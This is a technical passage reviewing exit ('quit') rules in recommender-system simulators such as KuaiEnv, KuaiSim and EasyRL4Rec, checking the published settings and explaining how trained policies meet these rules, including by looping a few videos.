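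The researchers also found that people with short histories reached their limit earlier. This would mean new users need less varied recommendations, but the method could produce the same result by chance. It sorts each user's recommendations into steps of increasing variety and sets the limit at the first step where usefulness fails to rise. With little data per user, the averages are noisy, so a false drop at an early step is more likely. The users also never saw these lists. A list that misses the next song someone played may still contain songs they would have enjoyed, so the study is better evidence that variety makes choices harder to predict than that it tires people.

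### What a realistic response would look like

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different stretches of time. Interest in a category could grow over the first few videos, as in the experiments by Woolley and Sharif, and still fall well before the fiftieth. In *Novelty Learning via Collaborative Proximity Filtering*, Kumar and Schrater (2016) summarize earlier research that found this pattern in music, where liking for a song rises with the first few plays, falls with more, and partly recovers after a break. None of the studies above shows when interest in a category of short videos starts to fall.

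The fall is probably gradual on average, but individual users might still lose interest suddenly. If a thousand users each abruptly tired of a category at different points, one after 5 videos, another after 12 and another after 40, their average watch ratio would still fall gradually. A user model could therefore use either a gradual decline or a sharp limit that varies from user to user. A single sharp limit for everyone would make the average fall suddenly too.

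People seem to differ in how they respond to repetition. In the randomized part of their study, Anderson and colleagues found that recommendations worked better for users whose listening was less diverse. In the formula Xu and colleagues fitted, earlier watching had almost no effect on people who rarely watched short videos and the largest effect on those who watched a moderate amount. There is less evidence that people tire of some categories faster than others. The rabbit-hole effect appeared with videos and images but not with short stories, which is a difference between formats, and the idea that people tire of comedy faster than of cooking is still a guess.

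Time away weakens the effect of recent viewing, whether that effect is boredom or a desire for more of the same. Long gaps in the Kuaishou data were associated with higher satisfaction, and the rabbit hole effect was gone after two days. A realistic user model would let the effect of recent viewing fade over minutes and hours, so that one unrelated video doesn't erase it.

A user model needs a separate term for exit, because people leave for reasons unrelated to the feed. The students in *WatchLens* exited after about 3 percent of videos even with a mixed list. If every video carried that risk, about 60 percent of users would be gone within 30 videos, however well the recommender varied them. Repetition would raise or lower the risk per video, but Kim and Lee found that offering more of the same barely changed it.

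## Quit rules added to KuaiEnv and other test environments

KuaiEnv's recorded watch ratios don't show when a user would have left, so Gao and colleagues hand-wrote an exit rule for *CIRS* and called it "feel bored then quit". Later tests use variants of this rule with different windows and thresholds, and some of the published settings can't work as written.

### The rule, step by step

When the policy picks a video, KuaiEnv does the following:

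1. It looks up the new video's tags.
2. It takes the last N videos of the session.
3. It counts how many of those N videos share at least one tag with the new one.
4. If the count exceeds a threshold, written n_Q, the session ends. Otherwise the policy receives the watch ratio and the session continues.

In the main *CIRS* test, N and n_Q are both 1 and sessions last at most 100 videos. Presumably, a user is meant to leave as soon as two videos in a row share a tag.

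In their 2023 paper on the Matthew effect, Gao and colleagues apply a stricter version to both KuaiRec and KuaiRand. A session ends when the policy recommends more than M items of the same category within N rounds. They set M = 0 and N = 4, so the user leaves if the new video shares a category with any of the previous four. Sessions last at most 30 videos, and no video appears twice.

The table shows one session under this version. The rewards are the invented scores from the earlier example, such as 0.90 for dance and 0.80 for comedy.

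| Step | New video | Previous four videos | Shared category | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dance | – | None | 0.90 |
| 2 | Comedy | Dance | None | 0.80 |
| 3 | Sport | Dance, comedy | None | 0.75 |
| 4 | Cooking | Dance, comedy, sport | None | 0.70 |
| 5 | Travel | Dance, comedy, sport, cooking | None | 0.65 |
| 6 | Dance | Comedy, sport, cooking, travel | None | 0.90 |
| 7 | Comedy | Sport, cooking, travel, dance | None | 0.80 |
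| 8 | Sport and cooking | Cooking, travel, dance, comedy | Cooking | Exit |

The second dance video doesn't make the user quit, because the first has just dropped out of the window. The eighth video does, because its cooking tag matches the video at step 4. Its sport tag alone would not have triggered the exit. With N = 1 the user would have stayed, since the seventh video was a comedy.

The session's total reward is 5.50 if the eighth video adds nothing. *CIRS* defines the reward this way, with satisfaction falling to zero once the quit rule applies. The 2023 paper doesn't specify whether the last video counts, and if it does, the total is 6.25. The difference matters most for policies that lose their users quickly, because counting the last video roughly doubles the total for a session that ends at the second video.

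### How strict the rule is

With M = 0 and N = 4, one category can supply at most 6 of 30 videos, so a full session needs at least five categories. Videos with several tags make a full session harder to complete. If every video had four tags, any five in a row would need 20 different tags, and KuaiRec has only 31.

A policy that picked at random from 31 equally common categories, with one tag per video, would show about 10 videos before the user left. Only about 2 percent of its sessions would reach 30 videos, compared with 39 percent if N = 1.

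Real Kuaishou users clearly stay for more than ten videos at a time. Users in the *CIRS* field study watched about 680 videos a day, so they would have to start 68 sessions a day if they left after every ten.

The rule also conflicts with the logs. The 2023 team used it to cut them into training sessions, and many of the cuts must fall in the middle of real viewing, where the user saw a second dance video and went on to the next video. A method trained on these sessions learns that the user left when they had stayed.

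### What the rule leaves static

KuaiEnv treats recorded watch ratios as fixed interests, so repeating a category doesn't lower its reward. In the session above, the second dance video has a reward of 0.90, the same as the first. The quit rule adds an exit to the transition function but doesn't change the reward function. Users can quit, but repetition never makes them enjoy a category or the rest of the feed less. The rewards therefore don't reproduce the gradual fall in watch ratio in the field study behind the rule.

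The user's reaction to a video also doesn't affect when they leave. Someone who replays a dance video three times leaves at the next dance video just as promptly as someone who skipped the first after a second. A policy could show 30 videos that the user hates, and the user would stay to the end as long as the categories varied enough. The low rewards would reduce the policy's score but not its session length.

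The rule counts videos rather than minutes, so a ten-second clip takes up as much of the window as a ten-minute one. It also gives every user the same tolerance for every category. These simplifications make the rule easy to compute and reproduce, but also make it easy for a policy to learn exactly where the limit is. Some policies stay within the limit by looping through a few videos, as a later section describes.

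### VirtualTaobao's distance rule

The original VirtualTaobao decides the length of a session in advance, so nothing the policy recommends can shorten it. For *CIRS*, Gao and colleagues replaced this with a rule based on similarity. They measure the Euclidean distance between the new item and each of the last N:

distance = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₂₇ − y₂₇)²)

Here x and y are the lists of 27 numbers that describe the two items. The user quits if any of the N distances is below a limit d_Q. The main test uses N = 5 and d_Q = 3.0 with at most 50 recommendations, and a shorter test uses d_Q = 1.0 with at most 10.

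A limit of 3.0 is so strict that a user given random recommendations quits at the second one. According to the paper, each of the 27 numbers lies between 0 and 1, so the largest possible distance is √27, or about 5.2. Two items chosen at random are typically about 2.1 apart and almost never as much as 3.0, so nearly any two count as too similar under the rule.

Gao and colleagues found that random recommendations failed to lengthen sessions. They attribute this to the fact that distances between random points become nearly indistinguishable when each point has many coordinates. That hurts the random policy only because the limit is above the typical distance. With d_Q = 1.0, the same policy would rarely trigger the rule. With d_Q = 3.0, each new item has to be at least that far from all of the last five, so a policy has to jump between extremes, for example by switching nine of the 27 numbers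 from 0 to 1.

The team also tried stricter limits, up to d_Q = 5, to represent pickier users. At d_Q = 5, no policy can keep a session going past the third recommendation. For any three items, the three squared differences in one coordinate add up to at most 2, so over all 27 coordinates they add up to at most 54. At least one of the three pairs therefore has a squared distance of 18 or less, which is a distance of at most about 4.2, below the limit of 5.

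Gao and colleagues found that their reinforcement learning policies did worse than the simpler recommenders at d_Q = 5, and attributed this to picky users leaving no opportunity to explore. In VirtualTaobao, though, the policies had nothing to discover by exploring. The scores at this setting measure how well each method chooses two or three items, not how well it avoids repetition over a session.

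### Settings that fail as written

*CIRS* states that a KuaiEnv session ends when "more than" n_Q of the last N videos share a tag with the new one. With N = 1 and n_Q = 1, this would require more than one match in a window of one video, so no user would leave. But in the test, users left many of the simpler recommenders early, so the program must have used a different comparison.

Several changes would repair the rule. The condition could be "at least" n_Q matches, the true threshold could be 0, or the count could include the new video itself. Under all three, the user exits as soon as one video in the window shares a tag with the new one. This holds for larger windows too, so the ambiguity probably doesn't affect the experiments in which the team varied N.

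The robustness test in the 2023 paper has a bigger problem, because its stated settings could not have produced its reported results. Gao and colleagues write that they varied the window N while holding M at 10. A window of four videos can't contain more than ten from one category, so the rule would never apply at the small values of N they discuss. Yet they report that users become less tolerant as N grows and that the ranking of the methods changes between N = 1 and N above 3. M was probably 0, as in the main experiment.

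Even when M = 0, "more than 0 items with the same category" literally describes any session with a single video in it. The condition makes sense only if it refers to earlier videos that share a category with the new one, as in the session above.

The two papers' wordings would also produce different exits at higher thresholds. Suppose the new video is tagged dance and music, and the window contains one dance video and one music video. The *CIRS* rule counts videos that share any tag, so it counts two. A rule that counts each category separately counts one for dance and one for music. If the user leaves when a count exceeds 1, the user leaves under the first rule and stays under the second. The rules agree whenever a single match is enough to make the user leave, so the difference matters mainly to someone who wants to test a more tolerant user.

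### Testing with and without a quit rule

EasyRL4Rec doesn't impose a single rule. Yu and colleagues let researchers choose the condition that ends a session, and mention boredom as one possibility. Their description of the experimental settings gives the cap of 30 recommendations but no window or threshold. In the library's documentation, Yu and colleagues list three test modes:

| Mode | Can an item appear twice? | What ends the session? |
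|---|---|---|
| FreeB | Yes | The quit rule |
| NX_0_ | No | The quit rule |
| NX_X_ | No | A fixed number of steps, X |

Even in FreeB, a category-based quit rule prevents immediate repeats, because a repeated video has the same tags. With M = 0 and N = 4, a video can be recommended again only after at least four others. It can still recur many times over a longer session, whereas under NX_0_ the policy must keep recommending new videos.

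NX_X_ has no exit, so a policy can fill the whole session with one category without penalty. A policy that scores well in NX_X_ and badly in NX_0_ is good at finding videos people like but bad at spacing out similar ones. Cumulative reward combines these two skills, so running both modes helps measure them separately.

### Patience instead of a category limit

In other simulators, users lose patience gradually. *KuaiSim* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives each simulated user a number called temper, which starts at the maximum session length. Temper falls after every list of recommendations, and the user leaves when it reaches a threshold. The starting value, rate of decline and threshold are adjustable.

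It is unclear whether higher rewards slow or speed the decline in temper. According to the text, less satisfactory recommendations reduce temper faster, but the published algorithm subtracts the reward from temper, which would have the opposite effect. If temper starts at 20 and the user leaves at 0, a policy earning 1 per step would lose the user after 20 steps, while one earning 0.5 would keep them for 40. Since the maximum is 20 steps, the text is probably right and the line in the algorithm is an error or a simplification.

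KuaiSim handles repetition separately, by lowering the chance of a positive response to items that resemble others in the same list:

response score = match between user and item − ρ × similarity to the rest of the list

The weight ρ sets the strength of the penalty, which applies only to repetition within a list. Ten dance videos in one list are penalized, but one dance video in each of ten lists is not. If the recommender shows one video at a time, as a short-video feed does, the penalty disappears because the list has no other videos.

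A user's past can still affect responses in KuaiSim, because Zhao and colleagues train its response model on histories from KuaiRand, so KuaiSim is not strictly a static user model. However, repetition from one list to the next affects responses only in the way the model learned from the log, and what it learned may be taste rather than satiation.

KuaiSim users leave because of poor responses, however repetitive the lists were. This is almost the reverse of KuaiEnv, where repeated categories make users leave even if they enjoyed the videos. If KuaiSim's response model predicts that a dance fan will enjoy every dance video, that fan will stay for a long session of only dance videos.

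*LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, from January 2026, partly closes this gap with the limited budget of interactions described earlier. Each repeated category shortens the session, whereas in KuaiEnv it ends the session at once. If a user has a budget of 20 interactions, each list uses one and each repeat uses one more, a policy that repeated a category every time would still get to show about ten lists.

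The table compares what these environments do when a category comes up again.

| Environment | What makes the user leave | Effect of repetition on rewards |
|---|---|---|
| KuaiEnv in *CIRS* | A tag shared with the previous video | None |
| KuaiRec and KuaiRand tests, 2023 | A category shared with any of the previous four videos | None |
| VirtualTaobao in *CIRS* | An item too close to any of the previous five | None |
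| KuaiSim | Temper runs out, faster after poor recommendations | Lower for similar items in the same list; between lists, whatever the response model learned |
| KuaiSim with the 2026 rule | A limited budget runs out, faster if consecutive lists repeat a category | None added by the rule |

KuaiSim also simulates when users return after an exit. Each user's probability of returning the next day rises with the reward, and the simulator uses this probability to draw a return time of one to ten days. A policy can therefore do badly by shortening the session or by lengthening the wait for the next one. But the return probability depends on the reward rather than directly on categories, so repetition has no separate effect on it.

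Real session lengths could in principle help set a simulated user's patience. The KuaiRand data behind KuaiSim contain 1,436,609 views in 246,738 sessions, or about 5.8 per session. But this version of the data omits many views, so the real sessions were longer by an unknown amount.

Some simulators leave such choices to the researcher. Zhao and colleagues describe RecSim as a configurable platform in which researchers specify how familiar items are to users and how a user's hidden state changes over time. Researchers could use these settings to write their own boredom rule. In *SARDINE*, Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2024) say a major benefit of simulators is that researchers can easily change the experimental setup, which lets them find general trends with less effort. That is a good reason to test a policy under several quit rules, especially when nobody knows which one resembles real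 users.

### Does the rule also end training sessions?

A policy can learn about exit only if the quit rule also applies in training. Suppose the invented scores are used again, with a discount factor of 0.9 and sessions of up to 30 videos. If training sessions never end early, showing only dance videos has a discounted return of 8.6, against 7.4 for rotating through all five categories, so the policy learns to show only dance videos and then fails the test. If the rule with M = 0 and N = 4 also ends training sessions, the return from showing only dance videos falls to 0.9, while the return from rotating stays at 7.4. The policy can then learn to vary its choices even though the user model's scores never change.

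The papers mostly present the rule as part of the test. In *CIRS*, Gao and colleagues say they added it to penalize filter bubbles "in evaluation", and in their description of training, the user model supplies rewards but no exits. The 2023 paper states that the evaluation environments "are not available in the training stage". Yu and colleagues also introduce their quit mechanism under evaluation. But in their sample training code, the environment returns a flag called "terminated" after each recommendation, the standard signal for whether a session has ended. The sample doesn't show what sets the flag, so it could be the quit rule.

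The published results are hard to explain unless training sessions did end early. In the 2023 comparison on KuaiRand, Gao and colleagues used the same DeepFM user model for several methods. A method that mostly showed the model's top-scoring items kept users for 4.9 steps. Choosing categories at random would give about 13 steps if KuaiRand's 46 categories were equally common. An ordinary actor-critic policy trained on the user model averaged 25.3 steps, which it could hardly have done without some information about the exit rule, since the model gave it no reward for variety.

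The researchers argue that a user model can generate as many sessions as training needs, whereas the logs are sparse. But more sessions would help a policy learn about exit only if the simulated user quit in some of them.

Tuning could also have leaked information from the test environments. The team chose each method's settings by trying many combinations in those environments, which favours settings that happen to produce long sessions there. This might explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to have made sessions twice as long as random choice would. The average also covers all 200 rounds of training, so it doesn't depend on picking a version of the policy that happened to do well.

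Some experiments include the exit in training by design. Corcoll and colleagues say the policy in their online method interacts with the original environment while learning, so any quit rule there affects training as well as testing.

If the Kuaishou experiments also worked this way, their policies were trained with the same quit rule that was later used to test them, and only the user model's rewards came from the log. In that case, a long session shows that the policy can learn a fixed rule from many attempts, which is easier than handling real users whose limits are unknown.

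A harder test would train policies under one quit rule and test them under another, for example with a window of four in training and six in the test. The 2023 robustness experiment may have done something similar, since the researchers varied the window "during the evaluation". But they don't say which window they used in training, so the results can't show whether the policies learned to offer variety in general or only to avoid repeats within a particular number of videos.

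## What trained policies do when simulated users can quit

When simulated users can quit, repetition lowers a policy's test score, but policies don't always learn to avoid it. In an experiment from October 2026, an ordinary A2C policy lost its simulated users after about eight videos. In a 2024 test, another A2C policy kept nearly all of its users to the end. Whether training removes the repetition depends on the learning algorithm, the data and probably the length of the window.

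### A2C with and without a mask

The 2026 experiment by Corcoll and colleagues uses the KuaiRand environment in EasyRL4Rec. A simulated user leaves when a new video shares a tag with a recent one, with the window for recent videos set to 10. Sessions last at most 30 videos. The policy can learn about the exit rule only from sessions that end early.

The researchers compared plain A2C with three versions that use a mask, a filter that sets the probability of some videos to zero before the policy picks one. The first mask bars any video that shares a tag with one of the last five videos, a rule that a language model proposed to explain why users left. The second extends the ban to everything shown earlier in the session, and the third applies the environment's true rule. Each mask is used in both training and testing. The table gives averages over three training runs, taken from the last 25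 of 100 rounds.

| Policy | Steps per session | Reward per step | Cumulative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain A2C | 8.1 | 0.467 | 3.77 |
| Mask on the last five videos | 12.3 | 0.546 | 6.74 |
| Mask on the whole session | 30 | 0.442 | 13.25 |
| Mask with the true rule | 30 | 0.522 | 15.65 |

Plain A2C did no better than chance. If KuaiRand's 46 categories were equally common and every video had one tag, a random policy would last about 9.5 steps under this rule. Pursuing immediate reward, which the researchers blame, may not fully explain the result, because policies that mostly showed the top-scoring videos lasted less than five steps on KuaiRand even with a window of only 4.

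The language model's rule covers only half of the true window, so a tag can return after five other videos, when the user still objects to it. Even so, this mask added about four steps and, for reasons the paper doesn't give, raised the reward per step.

Blocking every tag already shown keeps all users to the end, but gives a lower reward per step than any other version. Corcoll and colleagues think this is because the mask excludes videos the user would have accepted. With one tag per video, a 30-step session under this mask requires 30 different categories, whereas the true rule requires only 11 in rotation. Suppose a user's favourite category gives a reward of 0.60 per video, the next 0.59, the next 0.58 and so on. Showing the best 30 categories once each gives an average of 0.455, while rotating through the best 11 gives 0.554. The gap in the experiment was similar, 0.442 against 0.522.

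Although the whole-session mask produced less reward per step than the five-video mask, its total reward was almost twice as high because its sessions were more than twice as long. If real users were more patient than the simulated ones, accepting the lower reward per step would bring no benefit.

These results don't show that the policy itself learned to vary its choices, because the masks made repetition impossible. The paper is mainly about using a language model to decide which earlier actions deserve credit for a reward, but the researchers attribute the gains here to the masked system, not to that method. When they used the method to train a PPO policy on KuaiRand, the policy did worse than one trained on the ordinary rewards. They suspect this is because the language model was given mostly anonymous item and tag numbers.

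### Greedy policies and DORL in 2023

In their 2023 paper on the Matthew effect, Gao and colleagues found that policies trained on a user model could last much longer under the strict quit rule from the previous section, with a window of 4. Their table includes two simple recommenders that don't plan ahead. Epsilon-greedy shows the video with the highest predicted score, except for occasional random picks, and UCB (upper confidence bound) favours videos whose scores are high or still uncertain.

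The other three policies in the table below are actor-critic policies trained on the same DeepFM user model. MBPO uses the model's predictions as they are, and MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. DORL, the paper's own method, adds a term for variety:

training reward = predicted reward − λ₁ × uncertainty + λ₂ × entropy

DORL computes the entropy term by searching the log for users who had just seen the same items, in any order, and measuring how varied their next items were. The term raises the reward where that variety was high, so a policy that plans ahead earns more reward by steering towards such situations.

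| Method | KuaiRec: steps | KuaiRec: reward per step | KuaiRec: cumulative reward | KuaiRand: steps | KuaiRand: cumulative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 4.2 | 0.85 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 4.2 | 0.83 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| MBPO | 15.6 | 0.77 | 12.0 | 25.3 | 10.9 |
| MOPO | 12.8 | 0.89 | 11.4 | 25.0 | 10.9 |
| DORL | 26.7 | 0.77 | 20.5 | 27.6 | 11.9 |

The first two rows show most clearly how a quit rule exposes repetition. About four-fifths of what these recommenders showed on KuaiRec came from the dominant categories, and their users left after about four videos. Yet UCB earned more per video than DORL, and at those rates it would have earned 25.6 over a fixed 30 steps, compared with DORL's 23.0. With the quit rule, it earned less than a fifth of DORL's total.

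On KuaiRec, DORL's whole advantage over MBPO came from longer sessions, since the reward per step was the same. MOPO's uncertainty penalty raised its reward per step but shortened sessions by nearly three steps, which is consistent with the penalty's tendency to favour popular categories. On KuaiRand, the penalty made almost no difference, and DORL's sessions were only about two steps longer than MBPO's 25.

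The entropy term measures how varied the old recommender's choices were. It contains no information about boredom and doesn't refer to categories, but it happens to help under this rule. Gao and colleagues found that sessions grew longer as λ₂ rose, and they chose λ₂ = 5 for KuaiRec. Since they scale the entropy between 0 and 1, the term can add up to 5 per step, several times the reward for a typical video. For KuaiRand they chose λ₂ = 0.05, a hundredth as much, so the right weight depends heavily on the environment.

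DORL's ranking also depended on the window. In the robustness test, other policies trained on the user model earned more than DORL at N = 1, and DORL led only when N was above 3. The stated settings for that test can't be right, as described earlier. But the direction makes sense, because a diversity term can't help much when users object only to two videos in a row from one category.

Sessions with the four methods that Gao and colleagues trained on logs alone lasted between 3.0 and 5.1 steps on KuaiRec. On KuaiRand, every session with one of these methods, CQL, lasted exactly 9 steps, and seven of every nine videos came from dominant categories. This uniformity suggests that CQL showed every user much the same sequence.

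### Later methods under the same rule

Several later papers keep this quit rule and try to improve on DORL, mostly by correcting the user model's scores. *ROLeR* (2024) replaces each predicted reward with the average for the most similar users in the training data. *DARLR* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) trains a second policy to choose the similar users and keeps revising the predicted rewards while the recommender learns. Both keep DORL's entropy term and include a reference policy trained on the test environment's own rewards, so it has no prediction errors to exploit.

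| Method | KuaiRec: steps | KuaiRec: reward per step | KuaiRec: cumulative reward | KuaiRand: steps | KuaiRand: cumulative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORL | 26.7 | 0.77 | 20.5 | 27.6 | 11.9 |
| ROLeR | 27.0 | 1.23 | 33.2 | 29.3 | 13.5 |
| DARLR | 27.4 | 1.26 | 35.2 | 29.2 | 13.8 |
| Trained on the test rewards | 23.6 | 1.56 | 36.7 | 28.6 | 14.4 |

On KuaiRec, the better scores raised the total by more than 60 percent but lengthened sessions by less than one step. This fits the earlier distinction between getting scores wrong and leaving out exits.

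The policy trained on the test rewards had the shortest sessions of the four on KuaiRec but earned the most reward. It may have learned that an excellent video is worth the risk of an exit, or it may have learned the rule less well than the others. Either way, session length alone is a poor measure of success. Zhang and colleagues also make the opposite point, that chasing a high reward at each step often ends the session early.

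*Reward Balancing Revisited* (Shu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) changes the diversity term instead. DORL calculates this term from the last few consecutive items. The paper adds a second term, calculated from items drawn at random from the whole session so far, and shifts weight towards it as the session goes on. With this method, sessions on KuaiRand lasted 28.8 steps and earned a total reward of 14.1. Without either diversity term, they still lasted 26.8 steps, though the total reward fell to 11.3. So with a window of 4, most of the session length on KuaiRand doesn't come from rewarding diversity, which agrees with MBPO's 25.3 steps in the 2023 test.

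Two other datasets in these papers, Coat (ratings of coats in an online shop) and Yahoo (ratings of songs), can't be used to test repetition because every method reached the 30-step cap, including UCB and epsilon-greedy. Shu and colleagues attribute this to less overlap between the items' categories.

### Why A2C lasts in one test and fails in another

The strongest results for plain training come from the 2024 EasyRL4Rec paper, in which Yu and colleagues trained several standard algorithms on a DeepFM user model and tested them on KuaiRec. Sessions lasted 29.9 steps with A2C and 30.0 with PPO, so hardly any users quit early. DORL's sessions also lasted 29.9 steps, but it earned a reward of 22.5, compared with 25.2 for plain A2C, so its entropy term brought no benefit in this test.

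Other algorithms did much worse with the same user model. DQN, which estimates the long-run value of each item and picks the highest, lasted 15.9 steps. The successful algorithms are "on-policy", meaning they learn only from sessions produced by the current version of the policy, whereas DQN also learns from older sessions. Yu and colleagues suggest that on-policy methods better balance trying new items with using what they have learned, but don't test this explanation.

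In other versions tested, the policy outputs a list of numbers and the library converts it to an item. This conversion shortened sessions only moderately for on-policy methods, to between 24 and 28 steps. With off-policy methods, sessions lasted about 9 steps.

On KuaiRec, sessions lasted between 5 and 10 steps with methods trained on logs alone. CRR, the best of these methods, reached 9.8 steps whether its training log was in chronological order or shuffled. Satiation and exit depend on what came before, so a method that does equally well on a shuffled log has probably learned nothing about either.

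The next table compares plain actor-critic policies from the three studies. All learned from a DeepFM user model, and all tests had a cap of 30 steps.

| Test | Steps | Window | Can a video appear twice? | Rounds averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, KuaiRec | 15.6 | 4 | No | All 200 |
| 2023, KuaiRand | 25.3 | 4 | No | All 200 |
| 2024, KuaiRec | 29.9 | Not stated | Yes, judging by the results | Last 25 of 100 |
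| 2024, MovieLens | 10.0 | Not stated | Probably | Last 25 of 100 |
| 2026, KuaiRand | 8.1 | 10 | Probably | Last 25 of 100 |

The published results depend on the dataset. Yu and colleagues used the same library and training procedure for KuaiRec and for MovieLens, a set of film ratings, yet A2C lasted three times as long on KuaiRec. DORL did better than A2C on MovieLens, lasting 17.3 steps with a total of 45.8, compared with A2C's total of 32.4. A film can have up to six genres, which makes it hard to find several in a row with none in common, though the researchers don't give this as the reason.

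The data can't be the only cause, because sessions with plain A2C lasted 25.3 steps on KuaiRand in 2023 and 8.1 steps in 2026. The most obvious difference between those two tests is the window. A window of 10 requires 11 categories in rotation, instead of 5 with a window of 4, and makes good examples rarer in training. If KuaiRand's categories were equally common, about 8 percent of random sessions would get through 30 videos with a window of 4, and about 0.3 percent with a window of 10. This argument rests on arithmetic, however, and nobody has published a test that changes only the window for plain A2C.

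Whether videos can repeat may matter as much. The 2024 test must have allowed repeats, because A2C filled its 30-step sessions with fewer than ten different videos, as the next section describes. When repeats are allowed, a policy only has to find one sequence that satisfies the rule and loop through it. Under the 2023 rules it has to keep finding new videos, which could explain why session length under plain training on KuaiRec rose from 15.6 steps in 2023 to 29.9 a year later. The 2026 test was "free-running", which probably refers to the FreeB mode in EasyRL4Rec, where videos can recur. If so, the policy could have used a loop too, but the loop would have needed at least 11 videos.

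Results on Coat show how much such settings can affect the outcome. With BCQ, a method that learns only from logs, sessions lasted 4.1 steps in the test by Yu and colleagues and the full 30 in the test reported in *ROLeR*. The *ROLeR* test banned repeated items. If the test by Yu and colleagues allowed them, BCQ may have triggered the exit by recommending the same coat again.

The choice of rounds could explain some of the gap on KuaiRec, because the 2023 averages include the early rounds, when the policy had little training, and the 2024 averages don't. But the 2023 table reports an average of 15.6 steps for MBPO, with a spread of only 1.6. If that spread describes variation between rounds, the policy never came close to 30 steps. The 2024 result also comes from a single training run, while the 2026 failure occurred in all three runs.

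Another possible explanation is that Corcoll and colleagues drew videos at random from the policy's probabilities in training but always picked the most probable video in tests. Suppose a trained policy gives dance a 12 percent chance and ten other categories a little less each. Its training sessions look varied, but in the test it picks dance, and if its summary of the session barely changes after one video, it picks dance again and the user leaves. This wouldn't always happen, because A2C policies might also learn a clear sequence and follow it without error. Yu and colleagues don't say whether they used random draws or the most probable choice in their tests, so we can't tell from the two studies whether the switch is responsible.

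The policy's summary of the session could also be at fault, because a policy can avoid the tags of the last ten videos only if its state contains information about all ten. Yu and colleagues compared five ways of summarizing the session on KuaiRec, from a plain average to more elaborate neural networks, and sessions lasted 29.9 to 30.0 steps with every one. The type of summary therefore barely affected session length, but A2C already succeeded in that environment, so the result is weak evidence about a longer window.

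### A language model that picks the categories

Another way to prevent repetition is to take the choice of category away from the learned policy. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, from January 2026, describes one such system, LERL. A language model, Llama-3-8B, chooses the next categories based on which ones the user has seen and how they responded. A policy trained with PPO then picks items within those categories. After each session, the language model writes a short review of what kept the user satisfied or drove them away. Later prompts include three of these reviews, with a preference for those from sessions with a high total reward.

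The test uses KuaiSim with lists of six videos and sessions of at most 20 lists. It applies the gentler rule from the previous section, under which a repeated category shortens the session without ending it. DNaIR, which earns the highest cumulative reward of the older methods, adds a reward for diverse items.

| Method | KuaiRand: lists | KuaiRand: reward per list | KuaiRand: cumulative reward | KuaiRec: lists | KuaiRec: reward per list | KuaiRec: cumulative reward |
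|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 11.8 | 0.65 | 7.6 | 13.3 | 0.43 | 5.8 |
| PPO | 14.4 | 0.59 | 8.3 | 11.9 | 0.68 | 8.0 |
| DNaIR | 13.5 | 0.72 | 9.8 | 13.1 | 0.71 | 9.2 |
| LERL | 17.2 | 0.72 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 0.64 | 10.5 |

Even constant repetition leaves a session of about 11 lists, so these lengths need a different reading from the earlier ones. HAC, one of the other methods, lasted exactly 11.0 on KuaiRec with no variation, so it seems to have repeated a category every time. By the same arithmetic, PPO on KuaiRec repeated a category in eight or nine of its eleven or so chances, and LERL in about four of fifteen. The language model therefore removed much but not all of the repetition.

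Sessions became substantially shorter when the researchers removed the language model's choice of categories. This is good evidence that the choice of categories makes sessions longer, and it resembles the 2026 masking experiment, where a restriction from outside achieved what A2C had not learned. The comparison doesn't show that a language model is necessary, because a simple rule barring the previous list's categories would also satisfy this simulated user perfectly, and the paper doesn't include such a rule among its baselines.

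### When popular videos drive users away

Two papers from March 2026 change what makes the user leave. In one, *Fairness Begins with State*, satisfaction falls and the session ends early if the system keeps recommending popular videos, whatever their categories. The aim is to give less popular videos a fair share of the exposure. On KuaiRec, with sessions capped at 30 steps, DORL's sessions lasted 14.7 steps under this rule and A2C's lasted 13.4. BCQ's lasted 20.8, compared with 3.0 in the 2023 category test. Sessions with the paper's own method, which weighs popularity against the user's interests at each step, lasted 26.6.

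The simulator differs too, so the change of rule may not explain the whole reversal, but the exposure figures suggest that it contributed. On KuaiRand, about 97 percent of DORL's recommendations came from the most popular fifth of the videos. A rule based on categories would never penalize a policy for showing only popular videos, as long as the policy changed category at every step.

An exit rule can also fail to discourage repetition. In *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026), which builds its test on EasyRL4Rec, a session ends after a set number of consecutive videos from the most popular fifth. A policy could keep a session going with only dance videos, as long as it included less popular ones often enough to break up the popular ones.

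## Satisfying a quit rule with a short loop of videos

A policy can satisfy a quit rule on recent categories with very few videos. Under the strict version of the rule with a window of four, the user never leaves if the policy repeats five videos with no tags in common in a fixed order, because each video returns just after its last showing has dropped out of the window. For a window of N, the loop needs N + 1 such videos.

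In the earlier example with five categories, repeating one video each of dance, comedy, sport, cooking and travel fills all 30 steps and earns the full 22.8. The user sees each video six times, and the sixth showing earns as much as the first because the rewards are fixed.

If videos may repeat, no full session that satisfies the quit rule can earn more reward than the best loop. Any five videos in a row must share no tags, so their total reward can't exceed that of the user's best set of five such videos. A 30-step session consists of six blocks of five, and looping that best set earns the maximum in every block.

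### Signs of a loop in the KuaiRec results

The 2024 results from Yu and colleagues suggest that some trained policies satisfied the quit rule with a short loop of videos. The table adds coverage and diversity to the session lengths in the previous section. PG (policy gradient) is a simpler relative of A2C, C51 is a variant of DQN, and Intrinsic adds a reward for exploring more of the catalogue. The number of videos is coverage times the 3,327 videos in the test matrix.

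| Method | Steps | Cumulative reward | Coverage | Different videos | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 30.0 | 19.1 | 0.0015 | 5 | 0.8276 |
| PG | 29.9 | 18.9 | 0.0015 | 5 | 0.8273 |
| A2C | 29.9 | 25.2 | 0.0020 | 7 | 0.8291 |
| DORL | 29.9 | 22.5 | 0.0021 | 7 | 0.8307 |
| Intrinsic | 27.0 | 20.9 | 0.0274 | 91 | 0.8950 |
| DQN | 15.9 | 12.7 | 0.0505 | 168 | 0.8981 |
| C51 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 0.1027 | 342 | 0.8797 |

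A single session of 30 different videos would give a coverage of at least 0.0090. The first four policies have coverage far below that, so they must have repeated videos.

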